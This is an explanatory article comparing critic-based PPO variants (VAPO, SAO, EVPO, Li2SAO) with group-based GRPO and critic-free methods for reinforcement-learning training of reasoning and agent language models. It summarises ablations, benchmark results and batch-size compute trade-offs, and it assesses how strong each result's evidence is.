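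Yue and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model without any supervised examples. They removed each change in turn and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5% |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported it | 47% |
| DAPO | 50% |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33% |
| VAPO without the length-adaptive λ | 45% |
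| VAPO without the higher upper clip | 46% |
| VAPO without equal weighting of tokens | 53% |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54% |
| VAPO with one answer per question | 55% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

Three of the four largest drops came from removing the three repairs to the critic. VAPO would have scored below DAPO with the policy's $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95. Three repeated runs of the full method peaked between 60 and 61 percent, so the result did not depend on one lucky run.

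The evidence that a critic beats a group average is less direct. The scores for DAPO and GRPO came from earlier reports, and nobody tested how much of the gap DAPO would close with the imitation loss added. VAPO without that loss is probably the fairest comparison. It still leads DAPO by four points, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

The researchers argued that a critic can give each token its own credit, which a group average can't, and that a good critic can apply what it learned on one question to another. They concluded that critic-based methods have a higher performance ceiling if developers can train the critic properly. Other researchers have since treated the repairs as part of a competent PPO baseline. Wei and colleagues, for example, gave PPO separate $\lambda$ values and a length-adaptive $\lambda$ when they compared it with GRPO in 2026.

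### ByteDance's production model

Yuan and colleagues wrote that they had deployed VC-PPO in an internal ByteDance model, which scored 74 on AIME. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, April 2025), a report on a reasoning model from ByteDance's Seed group, disclosed more. The model is a mixture of experts that activates 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token. The report lists critic pretraining, separate lambdas and the length-adaptive $\lambda$ among its training techniques, along with the imitation loss and the higher clip. ByteDance also adopted DAPO's practice of dropping questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. It therefore still sampled several answers per question, so the critic did not save that computation.

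Seed1.5-Thinking scored 86.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8 for DeepSeek-R1. The starting models, data and rewards all differed, so these scores don't show which optimizer is better. Chen and colleagues compared the optimizers directly on a 150-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, where VAPO reached 79 percent and DAPO 73 in short test runs. VAPO's lead on the Qwen model was larger, at 10 points, but they warned that two runs of reinforcement learning on a reasoning model can differ by as much as that.

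ByteDance trained the Seed model on writing and conversation as well as math, using a reward model trained on human preferences for those two. Even for questions with known answers, another language model judged whether the response matched the reference. PPO was first used in language models to learn from human preferences, and the report is one of the few accounts of a critic in a large training run that combined such learning with checkable tasks.

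When ByteDance started reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on its own best answers, accuracy stopped improving sooner and ended at 54 percent instead of 58. The result is relevant to Llama 2, because Meta also fine-tuned that model on its own best answers, through rejection sampling, before running PPO.

The report documents ByteDance's choice in April 2025, and it can't show which optimizer the company used for the Seed models that followed.

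### Almost plain PPO at StepFun

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and later two smaller ones. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else 0, with no extra reward for format. The team used a clip of 0.2, set $\lambda$ to 1 and left out the KL penalty. In the team's tests, the penalty slowed training and lowered the final scores.

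Their critic was a copy of the base model with a randomly initialized output layer, so they avoided the problem that Yuan and colleagues had found with reward models. They also set $\lambda$ to 1, which let the final reward reach every token at full weight. A run with $\lambda$ at 0.95 improved slowly, and the length of its answers varied erratically.

The 32-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the version that DeepSeek had trained with GRPO from the same base model:

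| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DeepSeek's GRPO model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1% | 47.0% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| GPQA | 55.5% | 55.0% |

These differences are too small to favor either method. Hu and colleagues stressed that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers (64 for each of 128 questions), compared with 512 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If DeepSeek also used 512 for the smaller model, StepFun's run generated more answers in total.

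Hu and colleagues said they preferred PPO because it was stable and robust across model sizes and long runs without further modification. They noted that DeepSeek had used GRPO, but they reported no GRPO run and made no argument against it, so their reason supports PPO as a workable choice but not as better than GRPO. However, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports that the Logic-RL project found PPO, also with $\lambda$ at 1, significantly better than GRPO in accuracy and reward.

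"Plain PPO" also needs qualification. The team updated the critic 12 times per batch but the policy only once, so the clip had no effect and the method was much like the A2C that DeepMind had used in 2022.

StepFun got its best results with a $\lambda$ of 1, which was the worst of the four values Yuan and colleagues tried for the policy. Batch size may explain part of this disagreement. StepFun averaged each policy update over 8,192 answers, while ByteDance's VAPO runs used 512, and a larger batch averages out more of the noise that a high $\lambda$ brings. Neither team tested this explanation.

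### Cheaper and simpler critics, 2026

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed that a standard critic's predictions separated right answers from wrong ones only near the end of the answer. They kept a critic but gave every token in an answer the same advantage. The critic takes only the question as input and predicts the chance that the policy will solve it, and the advantage is the reward minus this prediction. If the critic predicts 0.25, a right answer gets 0.75 and a wrong answer −0.25. GRPO would subtract the same baseline if one in four sampled answers were right, but SPPO needs only one answer per question.

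On five math benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1 percent with SPPO, 57.4 with GRPO and 56.4 with PPO. SPPO averaged 58.6 with a critic of only 1.5 billion parameters. The differences in accuracy are small, and the comparison did not include VAPO. The stronger result is that SPPO reached GRPO's peak performance 5.9 times as fast.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced the critic with a small linear model that reads the policy's own internal activations. They also explained why sampling many answers per question can be wasteful. If a batch has $B$ answers, with $m$ for each question, the noise in the update is

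$$\frac{\Sigma_w}{B} + \frac{m\,\Sigma_b}{B}$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation among answers to the same question and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between questions. Going from one answer per question to eight makes the second term eight times as large. This assumes an equally good baseline in both cases, which GRPO can't provide with only one answer. Yue and colleagues had nevertheless found that 16 answers per question beat one by five points, even with a critic, and credited the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same question.

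Other work has questioned whether critics deliver the token-level credit that Yue and colleagues hoped for. In *TPPO*, a different Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped answers at several points and completed them many times from each point to estimate the true chance of success. A standard PPO critic correctly predicted whether that chance rose or fell between neighboring points 50.3 percent of the time early in training and 45.9 percent at the end, no better than a coin toss. In one example, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points while the critic's prediction rose slightly.

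Their new critic outputs a change in the log odds of success at each token and adds these changes up. In a separate test, it got the direction right 52.7 percent of the time, two points more than a standard critic with the same loss, but it raised average math scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO on two Qwen3 models. The gains suggest that critics have room to improve, but accuracy this close to chance is weak evidence that the new critic identifies individual good and bad steps.

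Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, let the training data decide whether to use the critic. For each question, the program samples several answers and computes the explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

where $G$ is the reward and $V$ the critic's prediction. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. A critic that predicted 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 has an explained variance of 0.77, and the program uses its predictions as the baseline. A critic that predicted 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 has −0.89, which means that it adds more noise than it removes. The program then uses the group's average reward, as GRPO does.

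On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. Pretraining the critic made learning faster and steadier, consistent with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The table gives the best success rate on each of four tasks. The first three tasks used 3-billion-parameter models, and math used a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake (grid game) | WebShop (online shopping) | Competition math |
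|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

EVPO did best on every task, but each task had only 32 test questions, so its lead of about four points in math is uncertain. PPO and GRPO were nearly equal in math, but PPO succeeded about twice as often or more in the three tasks where the model had to act over several turns.

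## GLM-5.2 and the return of the critic for agents, 2026

ByteDance and StepFun used critics for long mathematical answers in 2025. A year later, the argument for using a critic shifted to agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns, for example by running commands, reading the output and editing files until a program passes its tests. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SAO, a method that trains agents with a critic instead of GRPO's groups. They reported in July that SAO had helped train GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) that uses 40 billion of its 750 billion parameters for each token.

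### Why agents disturb GRPO

GRPO can't train on a rollout until every other attempt in its group has finished. This causes little delay when the rollouts are math answers of similar length, but agents' rollouts vary much more. In the coding experiments of Hou and colleagues, an agent could take up to 300 turns, and one attempt at a task might end after a few turns while another used all 300.

Many training programs also generate a whole batch of rollouts before they update the policy, which leaves GPUs idle while the slowest rollouts finish. Asynchronous training avoids this by having some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the policy with the rollouts that have arrived. Zhipu had already built such a system for an earlier model, and *GLM-5* (2026) cites severe idle time during long agent rollouts as the reason.

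The drawback is that the policy changes while the agents are working. Suppose it changes every five minutes, and seven of the eight rollouts in a group take ten minutes while the last takes an hour. With GRPO, the seven fast rollouts must wait another 50 minutes instead of entering training as soon as they finish, and the policy is updated ten more times while they wait. Learning from data generated by such an outdated policy can destabilize training.

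GRPO's single advantage per rollout is also a bigger limitation for agents, because one rollout may contain a good plan, a useful search and a fatal edit. Outside a simulation there may be no group of rollouts to compare, because a user normally asks for something once.

Zhipu's training of GLM-5 shows that an advantage can be calculated without a group. The reasoning stage used GRPO with groups of 32 and DAPO's clip range. In the final stage, earlier versions of the model acted as teachers, and a token's advantage was the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the policy's. Because this calculation didn't need a group average, Zhipu could set the group size to 1. SAO also uses a group size of 1 to train agents, but it calculates the advantage with a critic.

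### One rollout per task

In Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), the policy attempts each task once, and the finished rollout goes straight into training. A critic supplies the baseline, and much of the method is designed to make the critic accurate enough to do so.

Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a large amount of data, extending a fix that Yuan and colleagues had found for long math answers. During reinforcement learning, they update the critic twice for each policy update so that its predictions can keep up with the changing policy.

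Hou and colleagues also froze the critic's attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, and trained only its mixture-of-experts layers. The critic's gradients had been far larger than the policy's, and most of the excess came from the attention layers. The researchers suspected that the pretrained attention layers could already pick out the relevant tokens.

The next change concerns text that the model did not write. An agent's rollout alternates between the model's actions and the environment's replies, such as the log of a failed test. Ordinary GAE would step through every token of the log. SAO skips it and links the last token of one action to the start of the next:

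$$\delta = r_t + \gamma V(a_{i+1,0}) - V(a_{i,N})$$

Here $a_{i,N}$ is the last token of action $i$ and $a_{i+1,0}$ is the first token of the next action. If the critic predicts 0.5 at the end of a command and 0.2 after the environment returns a failed test, the error of −0.3 is assigned to the command. Skipping the log's tokens also keeps a long log from weakening later signals, because SAO multiplies them by $\lambda$ once between two actions instead of once per log token.

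Hou and colleagues set $\lambda$ with VAPO's length-adaptive rule, but use $\alpha = 1.5$ instead of 0.05. At the first token of a long rollout, this raises the weight on the actual reward from about two billionths to about one half, so SAO bootstraps far less than VAPO.

The last change replaces PPO's clip. Because the policy may change several times during one rollout, the program would need many old copies of the model to recompute what probability each token had. SAO instead stores the probability when the model writes the token and calculates the ratio $\rho_t$ from that. The policy's update for the token is

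$$f(\rho_t)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad f(\rho_t) = \begin{cases} \rho_t & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_l < \rho_t < 1+\epsilon_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SAO permitted ratios of current to original token probability from 0.7 to 6 for math and 0.2 to 4 for coding. If a token has a positive advantage but its probability has halved since the model wrote it, PPO would still push the probability up, because its clip never blocks a correction in that direction. SAO's math setting ignores the token, on the view that a policy can't safely learn from tokens written by such a different policy.

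GLM-5's agent training already used this masking, under the same name, Direct Double-sided Importance Sampling.

### What the critic added

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. In the math experiments, the model could run Python code while it reasoned. Each update used 128 rollouts, one for each of 128 problems, except with GRPO, which used eight for each of 16 problems. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 and on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems from ByteDance.

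| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| VAPO, without the masking | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| One rollout per problem, average of recent rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| SAO with one critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO with the whole critic trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |

The masking made the largest difference. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and VAPO after about 90. Adding the masking to GRPO kept it stable and raised its AIME score by 9.3 points, and SAO added another 3.8 points. GRPO's worst problem in asynchronous training was therefore stale data, which could be fixed without a critic.

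AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 3.8-point lead is about one more problem solved. Similar leads on BeyondAIME and two other competition sets make the result more believable. But SAO also trained on eight times as many different problems in each update, so the comparison doesn't separate the critic's effect from that of greater variety. The critic's advantage also depended on careful training. With only one critic update per policy update, SAO scored slightly below the improved GRPO on BeyondAIME.

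SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to a coding agent's work, measures whether an agent can fix real problems reported in software projects. The untrained model fixed 23.0 percent and GRPO with masking fixed 27.0 percent. SAO, which uses a critic, fixed 29.8 percent, 2.8 points more than GRPO.

Hou and colleagues also tried assigning one advantage to each turn instead of one to each token. After 400 steps, the better of two such versions scored 87.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8 percent for token-level advantages.

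Another experiment simulated learning from users whose tastes change. The model had to choose a writing style, and the rewarded style changed twice during training. GRPO does not fit this setting because each prompt gets only one rollout. SAO recovered faster after each change than a method whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, since that average still reflected the previous style. A language model judged the writing, so the test shows that a critic can follow a changing reward but is weak evidence about real users.

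There is less evidence from GLM-5.2. Hou and Li did the work while interns at Z.ai, so they were in a position to know how the company trained the model. But they don't compare GLM-5.2's scores with and without SAO, and all their experiments use the 30-billion-parameter model. They caution that the results may not carry over to smaller models, ordinary preference training or tasks with short rollouts.

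### How far SAO is still PPO

SAO keeps the critic and GAE, which developers had blamed for PPO's heavy resource use and instability. It drops the clip and updates the policy once per batch. Inside the permitted range, its update equals that of PPO without a clip, because $\rho_t \nabla \log \pi$ equals $\nabla \rho_t$. Among older algorithms, SAO is closest to A2C, which DeepMind used for Sparrow, but it adds a correction for stale data. A2C began as a simplified version of A3C, an asynchronous method.

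Hou and colleagues present SAO as a replacement for GRPO, but Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, used the same masking with a critic and called it PPO. In that sense GLM-5.2, as Hou and colleagues describe it, marks a return to PPO with its critic but without its clipping.

### Batch size and the price of a critic

Earlier comparisons had usually tested each method at a single batch size, 512 rollouts for VAPO and 128 for SAO. Wei and colleagues suspected that the winner might depend on batch size, so they varied it from 4 to 65,536. Most of their more than 1,200 runs trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. The other 96 trained language models.

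One set of language model experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems. The other trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that ran commands in a terminal for up to 64 turns and then received a reward based on hidden tests. The table shows the agent's average score on two terminal benchmarks, which was 18.0 before training. PPO used the length-adaptive $\lambda$, and a higher $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping.

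| Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the two methods tied at 2,048. In math, PPO's best version led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16, but GRPO had caught up by 1,024. Hou and colleagues measured SAO's advantage over GRPO with batches of 128. That advantage might also shrink with larger batches, but they did not test this.

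Wei and colleagues then estimated how much compute each method used. With batches of 128, PPO scored 33.8 on the terminal tasks using 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with those hours added, a single PPO run would use less than half as much compute as GRPO.

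At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less compute. Which method uses less depends on how much compute a rollout takes compared with an update. For the terminal agents, generating rollouts took about 80 percent of GRPO's GPU time, so a critic that makes each rollout more informative can save more compute than it uses. The estimates exclude the CPUs that run the agents' commands. CPU use grows with the number of rollouts, so including it would favor the small batches where PPO did best.

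### Bias and noise

To explain the pattern, Wei and colleagues measured how closely the direction of each update matches the true policy gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest. They focused on direction because common optimizers largely ignore a gradient's size. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, its expected value is roughly

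$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

The alignment $c$ is the similarity that a method would reach with unlimited rollouts, so a value below 1 reflects bias. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the estimates from individual rollouts vary. A larger batch shrinks the noise term $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the similarity above $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic usually lowers both $c$ and $\nu$.

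Suppose, for illustration, that GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000, while PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000.

| Rollouts per batch | GRPO's similarity | PPO's similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 2,048 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

With few rollouts, noise dominates and PPO points in the better direction. With many, PPO runs into its lower ceiling. The crossing point depends on the squared ratio of the two alignments, $k = (c_{\text{PPO}}/c_{\text{GRPO}})^2$, which is 0.64 here. The two methods are equal at

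$$B^* = \frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - k}$$

which is about 4,300 rollouts in this example. Less bootstrapping brings PPO's alignment closer to GRPO's, so $k$ moves toward 1. This makes the denominator smaller and moves the crossing point to larger batches.

The training runs fit this account. GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO in six of seven settings and tied with it in the seventh. It often only matched the versions that bootstrapped less, and on the running robot's longer tasks PPO mostly stayed ahead even at the largest batches.

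Longer tasks make GRPO noisier because each rollout spreads one final reward over more actions. For the running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. GRPO should therefore need larger batches to catch up on agent tasks than on single answers, and it did need larger batches for the terminal agents than for the math models.

Wei and colleagues made these gradient measurements only on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. Their explanation for language models rests on the similarity between the pattern of scores there and on the control tasks. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so their error estimates include variation between repeated tests but not between training runs. Both language models were small, and Wei and colleagues did not vary the critic's size.

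The critics were also given information that the policy did not have. The terminal critic was given the hidden grading tests and the agent's target state, and the math critic was given the correct answer and a solution. This does not bias the policy's updates, because the information doesn't depend on the action the policy is about to choose. In math, accuracies with and without this information were within 0.9 points of each other. There was no such comparison for the terminal agents, so an ordinary critic might have done worse there.

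### Without the pretrained critic

Zhipu's pretrained critic is not public, so other developers can't simply copy SAO. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, rebuilds the method without pretraining the critic, which instead starts as a copy of the policy. The paper compares this version with GRPO on Qwen3-4B, using the same asynchronous software for both.

The table shows accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 after 500 training steps. In the first task, the model wrote a single answer. In the second, it could call a Python interpreter over several turns.

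| Method | Single answer | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| SAO without critic pretraining | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Li2SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% |

GRPO did better on single answers and SAO on tool use. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. The final reward for a tool-using rollout covers an early plan, a tool call and perhaps a later mistake, which a critic can evaluate separately. A single solution has less to separate, so a group average works nearly as well. The explanation is plausible, but the final gaps are only about one or two problems out of 90.

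The untrained critic was a larger problem early on. After 100 steps, SAO trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on single answers and 6.0 on tool use. When the policy began learning, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on single answers and −5 on tool use, meaning its predictions were far worse than always predicting the average reward. Explained variance did not reach zero until about step 30 or 36, and before then the critic's errors largely determined the policy's updates.

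Li2SAO starts with eight rollouts per problem. The policy learns from GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict which rollouts will beat their group's average. Training switches permanently to one rollout per problem once the critic ranks a successful rollout above a failed one more than 65 percent of the time and its explained variance within groups exceeds 0.2, both measured as running averages over ten consecutive steps. If the critic has not met both thresholds by step 150, training switches anyway.

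This version outperformed the other two after 100, 200 and 500 steps. All the main experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model and competition math, so the tool-use results come from a setting fairly different from software engineering.

### One rollout without a critic

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) accepted SAO's argument against groups but did not adopt its critic. (They are not the Hu and Zhang at StepFun.) Their baseline is the average reward of the whole batch. If 40 percent of 128 agents succeed at 128 different tasks, each success gets an advantage of 0.6 and each failure −0.4. Unlike GRPO's baseline or a critic's, theirs does not account for how hard each task is.

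Failed rollouts often run longer than successful ones, which can give them too much weight in the update. Suppose a success has 1,000 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and a failure has 3,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. If every token counts equally, the success contributes 0.5 × 1,000/4,000 = 0.125 to the update's total weight and the failure contributes −0.375, so the update mostly pushes probabilities down. FlashREINFORCE averages within each rollout first, so the two contributions cancel.

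This is the division by length that Liu and colleagues had removed from GRPO because it favored long wrong answers. Removing it gives every token equal weight, which did harm in NVIDIA's setting. After about 150 updates, the average response had grown from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and 45 percent of responses hit the length limit. Hu and colleagues suggest that GRPO handles equal token weights better because its baseline compares answers to the same question, which tend to have similar lengths.

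FlashREINFORCE also handles stale data differently from SAO. It measures how much each token's probability has changed since the model wrote it, averages this over the rollout and discards the whole rollout if the average is too high. Masking a token leaves it in the context of every later token, so masking alone only partly solves the problem. On a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, training collapsed by update 1,237 when individual tokens were masked using the same measure and threshold, but stayed stable through update 2,160 when whole rollouts were discarded. This does not contradict Hou and colleagues, who reported stable training with masking for about a thousand steps, using a different measure and a larger model.

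Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 67.1 percent on three math tests with Python after training with FlashREINFORCE, and 60.3 percent after training with GRPO. GRPO was a weak comparison in NVIDIA's tool-use tests, however, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it stopped calling the tool within about 200 steps. A stricter test on single-answer math compared FlashREINFORCE with a version that differed only in using a group baseline. Across 30 evaluations, the two versions' scores differed by less than half a point on average, which is less than either one's score usually changed between evaluations. Groups were therefore unnecessary in that experiment, but dropping them did not improve accuracy.

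Hou and colleagues had found that a single-rollout method without a critic did far worse than SAO, but they had tested only simple averages of past rewards in place of the critic. FlashREINFORCE is a stronger critic-free candidate, though its main accuracy comparisons are with other methods that have no critic, so they don't show what a critic would have added. Hu and colleagues present FlashREINFORCE as a way to save compute and concede that a learned critic can assign credit better across the turns of a long task.
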